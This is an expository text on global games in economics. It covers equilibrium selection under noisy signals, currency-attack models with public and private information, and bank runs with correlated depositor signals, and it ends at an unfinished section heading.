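Because θ is common to both signals, the difference between the signals is the difference between their errors. A player who sees 0.4 cannot tell whether the error in that signal was positive or negative, since a θ of 0.35 with an error of 0.05 is as likely as a θ of 0.45 with an error of −0.05. The errors are independent and have the same distribution, so each player's error is equally likely to be the larger one.

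This is true at every signal, but it determines behaviour only at the cutoff, where "the other player's signal is higher" means the same as "the other player invests". Away from the cutoff, players can be much more confident about what the other will do. For example, a player who sees 0.6 thinks there is only a 12.5% chance that the other's signal is below 1/2.

The argument extends to games in which the players have different payoffs, or errors with different distributions. In a 2024 lecture, Oyama considers a cutoff for each player. Player 1, at player 1's cutoff, assigns some probability to player 2 being above player 2's cutoff, and player 2, at player 2's cutoff, assigns some probability to player 1 being above player 1's. With a flat prior, these two probabilities always sum to 1. At the cutoffs, each probability must also equal the confidence that the player needs in order to invest,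 so the two required levels of confidence sum to 1 as well, which is the boundary of risk dominance in asymmetric games.

For example, suppose that player 2 gets θ − 0.6 rather than θ − 1 from investing alone. Against an identical partner, player 1 would use a cutoff of 0.5 and player 2 a cutoff of 0.3. When they play each other, both use a cutoff close to 0.375. To be willing to invest at that cutoff, player 1 must think player 2 will invest with probability at least 62.5%, while player 2 needs a probability of only 37.5% that player 1 will. Player 1's cutoff is slightly above player 2's, by less than the size of the noise, and this small gap produces the two probabilities.

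### What happens as the error vanishes

Suppose θ is 0.4 and the errors are at most 0.001. Both signals are then between 0.399 and 0.401, so both players stay out. For any θ other than 1/2, both players always take the risk-dominant action once the errors are smaller than the distance from θ to 1/2.

So for every θ between 0 and 1 except 1/2, one of the two strict equilibria of the game with a known θ has no counterpart in the game with noisy signals, however small the noise. The missing equilibrium is "both invest" when θ is below 1/2 and "neither invests" when θ is above 1/2. If θ is exactly 1/2, each player invests with probability 1/2, independently of the other, so half the time only one of them invests.

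The missing equilibria return only when the error is exactly zero, for much the same reason as in the email game. If the errors are at most 0.01, a player who sees 0.4 knows that θ is positive, knows that the other player knows it, and so on for 20 levels. With errors of at most 0.001, there are 200 levels. But it is never common p-belief that θ is positive for any p above 1/2. In any set of signals that guarantees a positive θ, a player with the lowest signal assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to the other player's signal also being in the set, whereas a player who sees 0.4 needs to be 60% sure that the other will invest before investing.

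The cutoff at 1/2 lowers the players' payoffs. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each player earns about 0.375 on average, compared with 0.5 if both always invested.

Talking beforehand may help. In Morris and Shin's discussion, whether it does depends on δ, the extra payoff a player receives whenever the other invests. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which the players truthfully announce their signals and then invest whenever investing is efficient. If δ is positive, a player who plans to stay out would still like to persuade the other to invest, so announcements are not credible. No truthful equilibrium then achieves the efficient outcome, although partly informative talk may still improve on silence.

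### Many players

Now suppose there are many players, and the payoff from investing depends on l, the share of the others who invest. If a player's error is larger than 30% of the others' errors, then 70% of the others have higher signals. A player with a flat prior can't infer from the signal how his or her error ranks, so the share of the others with higher signals is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The others invest if their signals are above the cutoff, so a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff regards every value of l as equally likely.

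Morris and Shin turn this into a rule of thumb, in which a player estimates θ from the signal, supposes that the share of others investing is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and takes the best action. They call this action "Laplacian" because Laplace proposed treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The supposition is false away from the cutoff. When errors are small, a player whose signal is well above the cutoff should expect nearly everyone to invest. The rule still gives the right action, because a higher θ only makes investing more attractive.

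Acting as if l were uniform is not the same as acting as if half the others will invest. Suppose that, at the current θ, investing costs 0.25 and pays 1 if at least 70% of the others invest, and nothing otherwise. A player who expected exactly half to invest would stay out. Under the uniform rule, the project has a 30% chance of reaching 70%, so investing is worth 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 and the player invests. If the project needed 80%, investing would be worth −0.05 and the player would stay out. (As before, one action has to be dominant in sufficiently good states and the other in sufficiently bad ones.)

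Because the rule is so simple, economists have used global games widely in applied work. Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, a discussion paper from the German central bank, recommend them for judging when liquidity support, disclosure rules or capital surcharges would make a financial system more stable. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that with more than two actions, a single strategy profile still survives as the noise vanishes, but which one survives may depend on the distribution of the noise.

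### Common and private values at positive noise

In the private-value version of the investment game, a player's own signal replaces θ in his or her payoffs. With a flat prior and errors that average zero, a player who sees x expects θ to be x, so the cutoff is 1/2 in both versions, whatever the size of the errors. This agreement is a special feature of the example, in which the payoff is θ plus an amount that depends on the other player.

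In a version with many players, investing in a project costs 0.75 and pays θ(1 + l), where l is the share of players who invest. Others' investment therefore adds more to the payoff when θ is higher. With private values, each player's own signal x replaces θ in the payoff. A player at the cutoff expects l to be 1/2, so the cutoff solves 1.5x = 0.75 and is 0.5 for any amount of noise.

In the common-value version, the player also has to consider the correlation between θ and l. If θ is higher than the player's signal, most of the others have probably seen higher signals too, so more of them invest. Others therefore tend to invest when their investment is worth most to the player. If the errors are uniform between −σ and σ, this correlation adds σ/6 to the expected payoff and lowers the cutoff to 0.5 − σ/9. With errors of up to 0.09 the cutoff is 0.49, and with errors of up to 0.009 it is 0.499.

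The common-value and private-value cases also differ when some values of θ are more likely than others beforehand. The signal is then no longer the best estimate of θ, so a player with a common value has to adjust it using the prior. A player with a private value doesn't need this adjustment, but the prior still affects what they expect of the other player.

Both differences disappear as the noise shrinks. A player who knows θ almost exactly cares little whether the payoff depends on θ or on the signal. Morris and Shin prove their common-value theorem by showing first that, for small errors, a player's beliefs about l are almost the same as under a flat prior, and then that the remaining uncertainty about payoffs is too small to matter. The theorem is therefore a little weaker than the one for private values. For any narrow band around the cutoff, it guarantees that with small enough noise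 everyone stays out below the band and invests above it, but it guarantees nothing about behavior inside the band.

### Beliefs about one's rank

As applications multiplied, economists began to take the noisy signals literally, and critics objected that nobody knew what these signals were in real life. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) answer that noise is only a convenient way to relax common knowledge, and they look for the property of players' beliefs that produces a unique outcome. In the published version, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) trace this uniqueness to rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability the player assigns to having a higher payoff parameter than an opponent. They prove that each player has a unique rationalizable action when there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs, and they argue that this explains the selection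 results in the earlier literature.

*Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) uses the many-player investment game to extend the 2016 result from finitely many players to a continuum. The argument is short in this game and doesn't rely on signals or errors. Suppose that every player without a dominant action expects between 45% and 55% of the others to be less optimistic about θ. Consider the most optimistic player for whom staying out is still rationalizable. Everyone more optimistic invests, so this player expects at most 55% of the others to stay out. Staying out can then be a best reply only if the player expects θ to be at most 0.55. So everyone who expects θ to be above 0.55 must invest and, by symmetric reasoning, everyone who expects it to be below 0.45 must stay out.

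The restriction to players without a dominant action is necessary. If nobody could ever expect θ to be above 2, a player who expected 2 would know that nobody was more optimistic, and so would not expect to rank in the middle. But that player invests whatever the others do, so this rank belief does not matter. In slides on the 2007 paper, Morris and Shin accordingly impose their condition only on what they call undominated types.

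Uniform rank beliefs can also arise when the noise is large. In *Crises* (2019), Morris and Yildiz model each player's return as the sum of a common part and a personal part, where extreme values of the common part are much more likely than extreme values of the personal part. A player whose return collapses therefore attributes the collapse to the common part, learns very little about whether they have done worse than others, and must take the risk-dominant action. After an ordinary change, a player has a clearer idea of their rank, and both actions may be rationalizable. A sudden fall in returns to a mediocre level can therefore trigger a crisis when a gradual decline to the same level might not.

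### The dominance regions and the flat prior

A sceptic might say that the result depends entirely on its two least realistic assumptions, which are that one action is dominant in extreme states and that the prior makes all states equally likely.

The elimination cannot begin without the extreme states. If θ could only lie between 0.2 and 0.8, "always invest" and "never invest" would both be equilibria for any amount of noise. If θ could be very low but never above 0.8, the elimination would work upwards from 0 and stop at 1/2. Above 1/2 both actions would survive, as they do in the email game when the loss from attacking alone is small.

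However, the extreme states don't have to be likely, and the players can be sure that none has occurred, as they both are at θ = 0.4 with tiny errors. The payoffs in those states also do not affect where the elimination stops. Oyama notes that the action selected at a given θ does not depend on how payoffs behave at other values of θ, as long as the general assumptions hold. Van Damme and Carlsson do require a link to the extremes, which Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, describes as a continuous path of states from the one in question to a dominance region, with the same equilibrium risk dominant all along it.

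This is an answer to the sceptic only where such states exist. It is easy to imagine a bank so weak that every depositor should leave, but harder to imagine one so strong that staying is best even if everyone else runs. Chassang adds that the dominance assumption may fail when payoffs depend on decisions made earlier in the game.

The prior matters little when the errors are small. Frankel and colleagues point out that only a short interval of states is then compatible with a player's signal, and any continuous prior density is nearly flat over a short enough interval. Suppose that the prior density falls by 30% with every increase of 0.1 in θ, and that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A player then suspects that his or her signal is too high and thinks the other player's is 60% likely to be lower. In the private-value version, the cutoff rises to 0.60.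 With a standard deviation of 0.01, the probability is only 51% and the cutoff is 0.51.

Even with the larger errors, that game has only one equilibrium, because the 60% is the same at every signal. Morris and Shin (2007) show that the outcome is unique whenever players with higher signals do not expect to rank higher. They compare the players to students who know only their own exam marks. A student who thinks a high mark means the exam was easy may not expect to rank high in the class. The equilibrium can therefore be unique even when the prior slopes, but the cutoff is exactly 1/2 only if rank beliefs are uniform.

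The argument fails when the prior is about as concentrated as the signals are precise. Suppose that θ is normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the errors also have a standard deviation of 0.1. A player who sees 0.7 then believes there is a 79% chance that the other player's signal is lower. In the private-value version, Morris and Yildiz's condition is that the cutoff must equal the probability that a player whose signal is at the cutoff assigns to the other's signal being lower. Three cutoffs satisfy this condition: 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. Nearly all signals fall between 0.03 and 0.97, so players almost always invest under the lowest cutoff and almost never invest under the highest.

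Dividing both standard deviations by ten leaves several equilibria, even though the errors are then very small. Dividing only the errors' standard deviation by ten lowers the 79% to 56% and leaves 0.5 as the only cutoff. To leave only one cutoff, the errors have to be small relative to the players' shared uncertainty about θ, and a precise public signal reduces that uncertainty.

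## A currency attack with public and private signals

A public signal has much the same effect as a concentrated prior, because it pulls every player's estimate of the state towards the same number. Economists have studied this effect mainly in models of currency crises. A government pegs its currency by promising to exchange it at a fixed rate, and it uses foreign reserves to buy the currency when others sell. If enough speculators sell at once, defending the peg becomes too expensive and the government abandons it. The currency then falls, and the speculators profit.

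In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) wanted to explain when currency attacks happen. By most accounts, the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its crisis. A theory with several equilibria allows an attack at any time in such a period, but does not explain why the attack happened when it did.

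### The regime-change game

Later work mostly uses a simplified version called the regime-change game. Many speculators each decide whether to attack. The state θ is the strength of the peg, and the peg falls if the share of speculators who attack is at least θ. Attacking costs c, which is between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the peg falls.

| | Peg falls | Peg holds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 − c | −c |
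| Do not attack | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that θ is common knowledge. If θ is 0 or less, the peg falls even if nobody attacks, and if θ is above 1, the peg holds even if everyone does. In between, "everyone attacks" and "nobody attacks" are both equilibria.

Suppose each speculator sees a private signal x, and all speculators see the same public signal z. Each signal equals θ plus its own normally distributed error. The private signals have precision β and the public signal has precision α. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a precision of 4 means a standard deviation of 0.5. With a flat prior, a speculator's best estimate of θ is the weighted average (αz + βx)/(α + β), which has precision α + β.

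In the natural kind of equilibrium, speculators attack if their private signals are below some cutoff x\*, and the peg falls if θ is at most some value θ\*. Both x\* and θ\* can depend on z, and they must satisfy two conditions, where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y.

1. A peg of strength θ\* is only just weak enough to fall, so the share of speculators with signals below x\* is exactly θ\*: Φ(√β(x\* − θ\*)) = θ\*.
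2. A speculator whose signal is x\* is indifferent, so the probability that the peg falls, given x\* and z, equals the cost: Φ(√(α + β)(θ\* − (αz + βx\*)/(α + β))) = c.

The first condition gives x\* = θ\* + Φ⁻¹(θ\*)/√β. Substituting this into the second and rearranging leaves one equation for θ\*:

Φ⁻¹(θ\*) = (α/√β)(θ\* − z) + √(1 + α/β) Φ⁻¹(1 − c).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope α/√β. The left-hand side is a curve that rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as θ\* goes from 0 to 1. It is flattest at θ\* = 1/2, where its slope is √(2π), or about 2.51. A line no steeper than that crosses the curve exactly once, whatever z is. A steeper line crosses it three times for some values of z. So there is a unique equilibrium at every public signal exactly when α/√β is at most √(2π), which means that

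β ≥ α²/(2π).

For α = 1, β must be at least 0.16. For α = 4, it must be at least 2.5, so making the public signal four times as precise requires private signals sixteen times as precise. The requirement is demanding when signals are accurate. If the public signal has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the private signals can be at most 0.025. If the public signal has a standard deviation of 0.01, that limit falls to 0.00025, one-fortieth of the public signal's standard deviation.

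The table gives the solutions for α = 4, c = 0.5 and a public signal of 0.5.

| Private precision β | Possible values of θ\* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03, 0.5, 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.19, 0.5, 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.5 |

These equilibria differ greatly. If β is 1 and the true strength of the peg is 0.5, then 99% of speculators attack in the equilibrium with the highest θ\*, while only 1% attack in the equilibrium with the lowest. The middle equilibrium is peculiar because better public news about the peg makes the peg fall in more states.

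When the test fails, there are several equilibria only for a middle range of public signals. With β = 1 there are three only when z is between about 0.41 and 0.59, and with β = 2 only when it is between about 0.485 and 0.515. Outside these ranges, the public signal is high or low enough to leave only one. Where θ\* is unique, eliminating strategies from both ends leads to it, which rules out any other kind of equilibrium. Where there are three solutions, the elimination stops at the outer two.

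Public news can have a large effect even when the equilibrium is unique. With α = 4 and β = 3, suppose that the public signal falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A speculator's estimate of θ falls by less than 0.006, but θ\* rises from 0.50 to 0.60, so pegs with θ between 0.50 and 0.60 now fall too. The effect is large because each speculator knows that all the others have seen the same bad news and that they know this of each other. Morris and Shin use this effect to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers restate the obvious.

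### Two routes to perfect information

As either signal becomes perfectly precise, speculators come to know θ exactly. But the two routes lead to different predictions.

If β grows while α stays fixed, the line in the equation becomes flat and θ\* approaches 1 − c, regardless of the public signal. Under the uniform rule from the previous section, a speculator at the cutoff expects a peg of strength θ\* to fall with probability 1 − θ\*, and is indifferent only if this probability equals c. At c = 0.5, a peg of strength 0.4 always falls, so "nobody attacks" is no longer an equilibrium there, although it is a strict equilibrium when θ is common knowledge.

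Morris and Shin (1998) model a currency attack in which all information beyond the uniform prior is private. A successful attacker gains the fall in the exchange rate less a transaction cost t, and the fall is larger when the economy is weaker. The government weighs the value of the peg against the cost of defending it. Morris and Shin prove that when the errors in the private signals are small, there is a single critical state, and the government abandons the peg in that state and all weaker ones. In *Speculative Attacks*, Heinemann and Illing (2000) extend the result to a broader class of probability distributions and show that it holds even if speculators can condition their behaviour on sunspots, which are random events with no bearing on payoffs.

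In Morris and Shin's formula for negligible noise, the critical state is the one where the exchange rate falls by exactly 2t. They reason that a speculator at the cutoff thinks the peg equally likely to fall or hold, which is right only if half of the speculators are needed to bring it down. If a share a is needed, the uniform rule gives a probability of 1 − a that the peg falls, so the fall in the exchange rate at the critical state must be t/(1 − a). With t = 0.1, speculators attack for a fall of more than 0.2 if half of them are needed, but only for a fall of more than 0.4 if three quarters are. The correction affects one of the paper's policy conclusions, that the total wealth of speculators hardly matters when their information is precise. If speculators are richer, a smaller share of them can bring down the peg, so a is lower and attacks occur in more states.

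If α grows instead while β stays fixed, the line becomes ever steeper. For any θ between 0 and 1, the peg then almost certainly falls in one equilibrium and almost certainly holds in another, as under common knowledge.

As both precisions grow, whether the equilibrium is unique depends on α/√β. If β = α², this ratio is always 1, and the equilibrium is unique however accurate the signals become. If β = α, the ratio is √α, and some public signals allow several equilibria once α exceeds 2π (about 6.3).

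Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, generalizes this result. The equilibria converge to those of the common-knowledge game if the variance of the public signal goes to zero at more than half the rate of the private signals' variance, which in the notation used here means that α/√β grows without limit. Hellwig also shows that the same condition determines whether common p-belief converges to common knowledge.

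A numerical example shows why the two questions have the same answer. Suppose there are two speculators, the public signal is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and private signals have a standard deviation of 0.001. A speculator with a private signal of 0.1 gives it a hundred times as much weight as the public signal, so the public signal raises the speculator's estimate of θ by only 0.004. But the other speculator's signal has a standard deviation of only 0.0014 around this estimate, so the increase is nearly three standard deviations. The speculator is therefore more than 99% sure that the other has seen a higher signal. So whenever both private signals are above 0.1, it is common 0.99-belief that θ is positive. Without a public signal and with a flat prior, this could not be common p-belief for any p above 1/2. More generally, when private signals are much more precise than the public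 signal, the public signal moves the estimate by an amount proportional to α/β, while the typical gap between private signals is proportional to 1/√β, so the ratio of the two is proportional to α/√β.

In an earlier working paper, *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium*, Hellwig (2000) concluded that Morris and Shin's critique of multiple equilibria is not robust, since several equilibria can remain in the limit if there is some valuable public information. This is a fair objection to treating uniqueness as the normal result of small noise, but it does not show that multiplicity is the normal result, because each result holds on its own set of paths to the limit.

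The dependence on the path also complicates Morris and Shin's advice that governments make prominent public announcements. They argue that speculators may attack a sound currency because they worry about each other's beliefs, and that an announcement everyone hears can restore common knowledge that the currency is sound. They suggest that the $40 billion rescue package for the peso worked more because it was so public than because of its size. Such an announcement does rule out an attack if θ is above 1, but if θ is between 0 and 1, a precise announcement makes an equilibrium without an attack possible without ruling out one with an attack.

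### Prices as public signals

So far, α and β could vary independently. Angeletos and Werning (2006) argue in *Crises and Prices* that the two are linked in a real crisis, because much public information comes from the private information of the people involved. For example, in the months before Argentina's 2001–2002 crisis, the news media reported the steady deterioration of bank deposits and the peso's forward rate, and people making economic decisions watched these figures closely.

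Angeletos and Werning let speculators trade an asset before deciding whether to attack. The asset pays θ. A trader with private signal x buys (β/γ)(x − p), where p is the price and γ measures risk aversion. Adding over all traders gives a total demand of (β/γ)(θ − p). Supply is random and nobody observes it, so the price does not reveal θ exactly. Setting demand equal to supply gives a price equal to θ plus an error with standard deviation γs/β, where s is the standard deviation of supply.

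The price is therefore a public signal with precision β²/(γs)². Doubling the precision of private signals makes the price four times as precise, because better-informed traders bet more heavily on their information, which moves the price more relative to the random supply. The table applies the test for uniqueness with γs = 1.

| Private precision β | Precision of the price | β needed for uniqueness | Equilibria |
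|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | One |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | Three at some prices |
| 4 | 16 | 41 | Three at some prices |

More precise private signals now have the opposite effect and bring back the other equilibria. The equilibrium is unique only when β is below about 1.8. As the private noise vanishes, there is again one equilibrium in which every peg with θ between 0 and 1 falls and another in which every such peg holds.

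The argument does not require a market. In Angeletos and Werning's simplest example, N randomly chosen people go on a talk show and announce their private signals to everyone else. Their announcements provide a public signal with precision Nβ. There are several equilibria when β exceeds 6.3 with one guest, or 0.063 with ten.

In another version, the asset pays more when fewer speculators attack, as a country's shares might. A higher price then discourages attacks, which raises the asset's return, so traders may want more of it when it is more expensive. For some values of θ and supply, the market has three equilibrium prices.

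How much information the price reveals depends on the details of the market. Suppose that the asset pays θ plus an unpredictable random amount. Even traders who know θ perfectly then face some risk and restrict their bets. This puts a ceiling on the precision of the price, so sufficiently precise private signals make the equilibrium unique again. Several equilibria occur at most for intermediate levels of private precision. If the asset's return depends on the attack, however, they persist in the limit even with this extra risk. Angeletos and Werning concede that their limit result is sensitive to such details, but they expect better private information to improve public information more generally.

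### Watching the other speculators

People in a crisis also watch each other directly. Angeletos and Werning study a public signal of the share of speculators attacking and find several equilibria when the noise is small. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, find several equilibria with private signals of others' actions. This is more surprising, since precise private signals of θ favour uniqueness.

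In one example, each speculator observes the share of speculators who attack, with a private error of less than 1/2. Suppose that everyone attacks if θ is below some number t between 0 and 1, and nobody attacks otherwise. When θ is below t, the share attacking is 1, so every signal is above 1/2. When θ is t or higher, the share is 0, so every signal is below 1/2. Each speculator can therefore tell what the others are doing and does best to do the same. This holds for every t between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

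With normally distributed errors nobody can be certain, but a similar process can occur. Suppose that speculators see only a private signal of the attack's size minus the peg's strength. If the share attacking rises slightly, everyone's signal rises by the same amount, and more speculators cross the threshold for attacking. When the signals' precision is above 2π (a standard deviation below 0.4), the initial increase can lead to a larger second one. The attack then keeps growing, and several equilibria exist.

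*Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2019) explains that signals of actions have two effects. They contain evidence about θ, which should make coordination harder, as other private evidence does. They also show what the others are doing, and this second effect is stronger when the signals are precise. The paper suggests that banks traditionally have large lobbies so that a queue does not reach the street, where other depositors would see it.

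Signals of simultaneous actions pose a difficulty, since nobody can see an action before it happens. Grafenhofer and Kuhle interpret their equilibria as steady states, such as a queue that nobody wants to join or leave outside a bank that has not yet opened. Angeletos and Werning refer to a version with early and late attackers that gives similar results.

Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, separates preparing an action from carrying it out, and reaches a different conclusion. Two players each prepare either a risky cooperative action or a safe one, see a noisy signal of what the other has prepared, and then either go ahead or start again after a delay. Neither can go ahead without the other's consent. Suppose that players occasionally prepare the cooperative action by mistake. If the signals are precise and delay reduces payoffs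 only slightly, a player can prepare to cooperate and wait for a sign that the other has done so too. Both playing safe is then no longer an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the players almost certainly cooperate. The result depends on the veto, because all the equilibria of the original game return if either player can force both plans to go ahead without reducing their own payoff. A speculator cannot veto other people's attacks, so Grafenhofer and Kuhle's result seems more relevant to currency crises.

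### Whether the several equilibria are robust

In the game with exogenous signals, there are three equilibria at some public signals when the test fails. If the line crosses the curve at θ\* and is not tangent to it there, a small change in α or β moves the crossing only slightly. For example, with α = 4 and z = 0.5, raising β from 1 to 1.1 lowers the highest θ\* from 0.97 to 0.96.

An equilibrium can disappear only if the line touches the curve without crossing it. With α = 4 and β = 1, this happens at a public signal of about 0.59, where the possible values of θ\* are 0.83 and 0.01. At any higher public signal, the equilibrium near 0.83 no longer exists, and speculators who had been playing it would have to switch to one in which almost every peg with a positive θ holds. Such points are rare, so nearly all the equilibria survive small changes in precision, including the peculiar one in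 the middle.

This is a weak test, because the errors remain normal and the payoffs stay the same. Rare changes in payoffs can remove equilibria that pass it. Suppose everyone knows that θ is 0.4 and c is 0.5, so that "nobody attacks" is a strict equilibrium. Suppose also that there is a tiny probability of an event that makes attacking profitable whatever others do, and that each speculator has slightly noisy private evidence of how close the event came to happening. Speculators who know that the event happened will attack. By the uniform rule, a speculator on the edge of this group believes there is about a 60% chance that at least 40% of the others will attack, which is enough to justify joining them. Attacking can then spread to everyone by contagion, so that "nobody attacks" is no longer an equilibrium.

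### Predictions that hold in every equilibrium

*Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2013) examines what the equilibria of a currency-attack game have in common. In this game, a policy maker knows θ and can take a costly step, such as raising interest rates, before speculators decide whether to attack. Speculators see the policy and a private signal of θ. Because the policy may reveal something about θ, it acts as a public signal, and the game has many equilibria.

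Angeletos and Pavan rule out strategies that cannot be part of any equilibrium, rather than constructing particular equilibria. They find that in each equilibrium, all policy makers who intervene do so at the same level, and speculators who see this level do not attack. In a simple case of their model, the policy maker gains θ if the peg survives and pays s to raise interest rates to s, and attacking costs speculators 0.5. If speculators don't attack when they see s, a policy maker with θ below s still finds it too expensive to intervene, and the peg falls. One with θ slightly above s raises rates to s and saves the peg. One with a much higher θ doesn't need to intervene, because few speculators have signals low enough to make them attack. There is an equilibrium of this kind for every s between 0 and 0.5, and also one in which no policy maker intervenes and the peg falls whenever θ is 0.5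 or less.

An observer who doesn't know which equilibrium the speculators are playing can still say a good deal:

- The peg never survives when θ is 0 or less, and never falls when θ is above 0.5.
- Between these values, a stronger peg is never more likely to fall. If the observer thinks every s between 0 and 0.5 equally likely, the peg falls with probability 80% at θ = 0.1 and 20% at θ = 0.4.
- Policy makers intervene only at intermediate values of θ, and the range in which they do so shrinks to nothing as private signals become precise.

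When θ is common knowledge, none of this follows. For any θ between 0 and 1, the peg may fall or hold, stronger pegs may fall where weaker ones hold, and the policy maker may raise interest rates to any level up to θ. So private noise greatly narrows the possible outcomes but does not select a single equilibrium.

If the policy maker could commit to an interest rate before learning θ, the equilibrium would be unique, and the peg would fall whenever θ is at most 0.5. Angeletos and Pavan show that only a policy maker who expects θ to be high could prefer to commit. A weak policy maker is at least as well off with the option to intervene, even though that option creates extra equilibria.

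Rare events can eliminate equilibria in this game too. In some equilibria, speculators attack regardless of their private signals unless the policy maker intervenes, so even the strongest policy makers must intervene. Angeletos and Pavan exclude these equilibria by assumption, on the grounds that they are fragile. Suppose that policy makers with θ above some very high level are occasionally unable to intervene, and that speculators cannot observe when this happens. A speculator with a very high signal who sees no intervention then concludes that θ is very high and does not attack. These equilibria therefore disappear, however small the probability that such policy makers are unable to intervene.

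Angeletos and Pavan suspect that a rich enough set of changes to the players' information would also leave a single equilibrium in their game, but that which equilibrium remained would depend on the change. The observer would then be unsure which change was right, rather than which equilibrium the speculators were playing, but would make the same predictions.

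## A bank run when depositors' signals become more alike

A more precise public signal gives speculators more information about the peg and also helps them predict each other. Basak and colleagues isolate the second effect. They hold fixed each player's probability of seeing each signal in each state, so no player's belief about the state changes, and vary only how often the players see the same signal.

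The motivating case is the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which researchers and journalists have linked to depositors reading the same information on Twitter. More correlated signals can make a large run impossible, although one might expect them always to make it easier to sustain.

### The class of games

Each player either acts or does not. If A of the other players act, a player's gain from acting is

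α(θ) + β(θ)h(A).

Here α and β are payoff functions, not the precisions they stood for in the currency game. The term α(θ) depends only on the state. The weight β(θ), which is never negative, is how much the others' actions matter in that state. The function h is increasing and affine, so each further player who acts raises h by the same amount. The bank game with two depositors has the payoffs of the investment game, with staying as the action, so α(θ) is θ − 1, β(θ) is 1 and h(A) is A.

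Because h is linear, players care only about the expected number of others who act. The class therefore excludes the regime-change game with many speculators, where the payoff jumps when the attack reaches a critical size. Basak and colleagues fit currency attacks into the class by assuming that the peg's probability of survival rises linearly with the number of speculators who refrain from attacking.

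The analysis covers only equilibria in which all players use the same pure strategy. For common-value games, it covers cutoff equilibria, in which players act if their signals are at or above some level.

### Two depositors

In the example, θ is 3/2, 1/2 or −1/2, and each of the two depositors sees a good, middle or bad signal. The following probabilities are made up to fit the example. The three states are equally likely. Both depositors see the good signal if θ is 3/2 and the bad one if θ is −1/2. If θ is 1/2, each sees the good signal with probability 0.4, the middle one with probability 0.4 and the bad one with probability 0.2.

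A depositor with a good signal expects θ to be 1.21 and stays whatever the other depositor does. A depositor with a bad signal expects θ to be −0.33 and runs. Only a depositor with the middle signal, who knows that θ is 1/2, has to consider what the other will do. This depositor's expected payoff from staying is the probability that the other stays, minus 1/2.

The table gives the joint probabilities of the two signals when θ is 1/2. The first number in each cell is for independent signals, and the second, if there is one, is for signals with a correlation of 0.18.

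| | Other sees bad | Other sees middle | Other sees good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sees bad** | 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.13 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
| **Sees middle** | 0.08 → 0.13 | 0.16 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.21 |
| **Sees good** | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.16 |

In the largest possible run, depositors stay only after a good signal. With independent signals, a depositor with the middle signal thinks there is a 0.16/0.40 = 0.4 probability that the other depositor has a good signal. Staying is worth −0.1, so the depositor runs, and the large run is an equilibrium. With correlated signals, the probability is 0.21/0.40 = 0.525. Staying is now worth 0.025, so the large run is no longer an equilibrium.

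Running only after a bad signal remains an equilibrium, because staying after a middle signal is still worth 0.175. The expected number of depositors who run in the worst equilibrium therefore falls from 1.07 to 0.80.

The correlation rises because the two depositors now rarely get opposite signals. Each signal must remain as likely as before, so the probability taken from opposite signals moves to pairs of neighbouring signals, and the chance that both depositors see the middle signal falls from 0.16 to 0.06. A depositor who sees the middle signal now has less reason to think the other saw it too, and the choice made at that signal decides whether the large run is possible.

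The example needs an asymmetric prior or asymmetric signals. In the paper's introduction, the two extreme states are equally likely. If the signals are symmetric too, a depositor with the middle signal expects θ to be 1/2 and thinks the other depositor is as likely to have seen good news as bad. The probability of good news therefore can't exceed 1/2, so the large run always remains an equilibrium. In their appendix, Basak and colleagues make the prior asymmetric, with the state 3/2 twice as likely as −1/2. The example above uses a symmetric prior with asymmetric signals.

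### A better measure of similarity

Correlation describes the pair of signals as seen from outside, whereas a player's choice depends on beliefs given his or her own signal. Basak and colleagues therefore compare those beliefs. Let F and G be two joint distributions of the signals that give each player the same chance of each signal. Write F(· | s) for the beliefs, under F, of a player with signal s about another player's signal. F is more similar than G in the contour-set order if, for every s,

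- F(other's signal ≥ t | s) ≥ G(other's signal ≥ t | s) for every t ≤ s, and
- F(other's signal ≤ t | s) ≥ G(other's signal ≤ t | s) for every t ≥ s.

In other words, players think another player's signal is at least as likely as before to fall in any given range that includes their own.

The correlated signals in the example fail this test. With independent signals, a depositor with the middle signal thinks there is a 60% chance that the other's signal is middle or bad, but with correlated signals the chance falls to 47.5%. The order doesn't rank the independent signals as more similar either, because they make a depositor with a good signal less confident that the other's signal is middle or good.

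We can make independent signals more alike by moving 0.05 of probability out of each of the two cells where one depositor sees the middle signal and the other sees the good one. We add 0.05 to the cell where both see the middle signal and 0.05 to the cell where both see the good one. A depositor with the middle signal then thinks there is only a 27.5% chance that the other has seen good news, and the large run becomes easier to sustain.

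A stricter order, concentration along the diagonal, requires each player to think it more likely than before that another player has seen exactly the same signal, and no more likely that the other has seen any particular different signal. The contour-set order allows a player with signal 2 to think signal 3 more likely than before, as long as more distant signals become less likely. With two players, greater similarity in either sense implies at least as much correlation, but the example shows that the reverse is false.

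### The theorem

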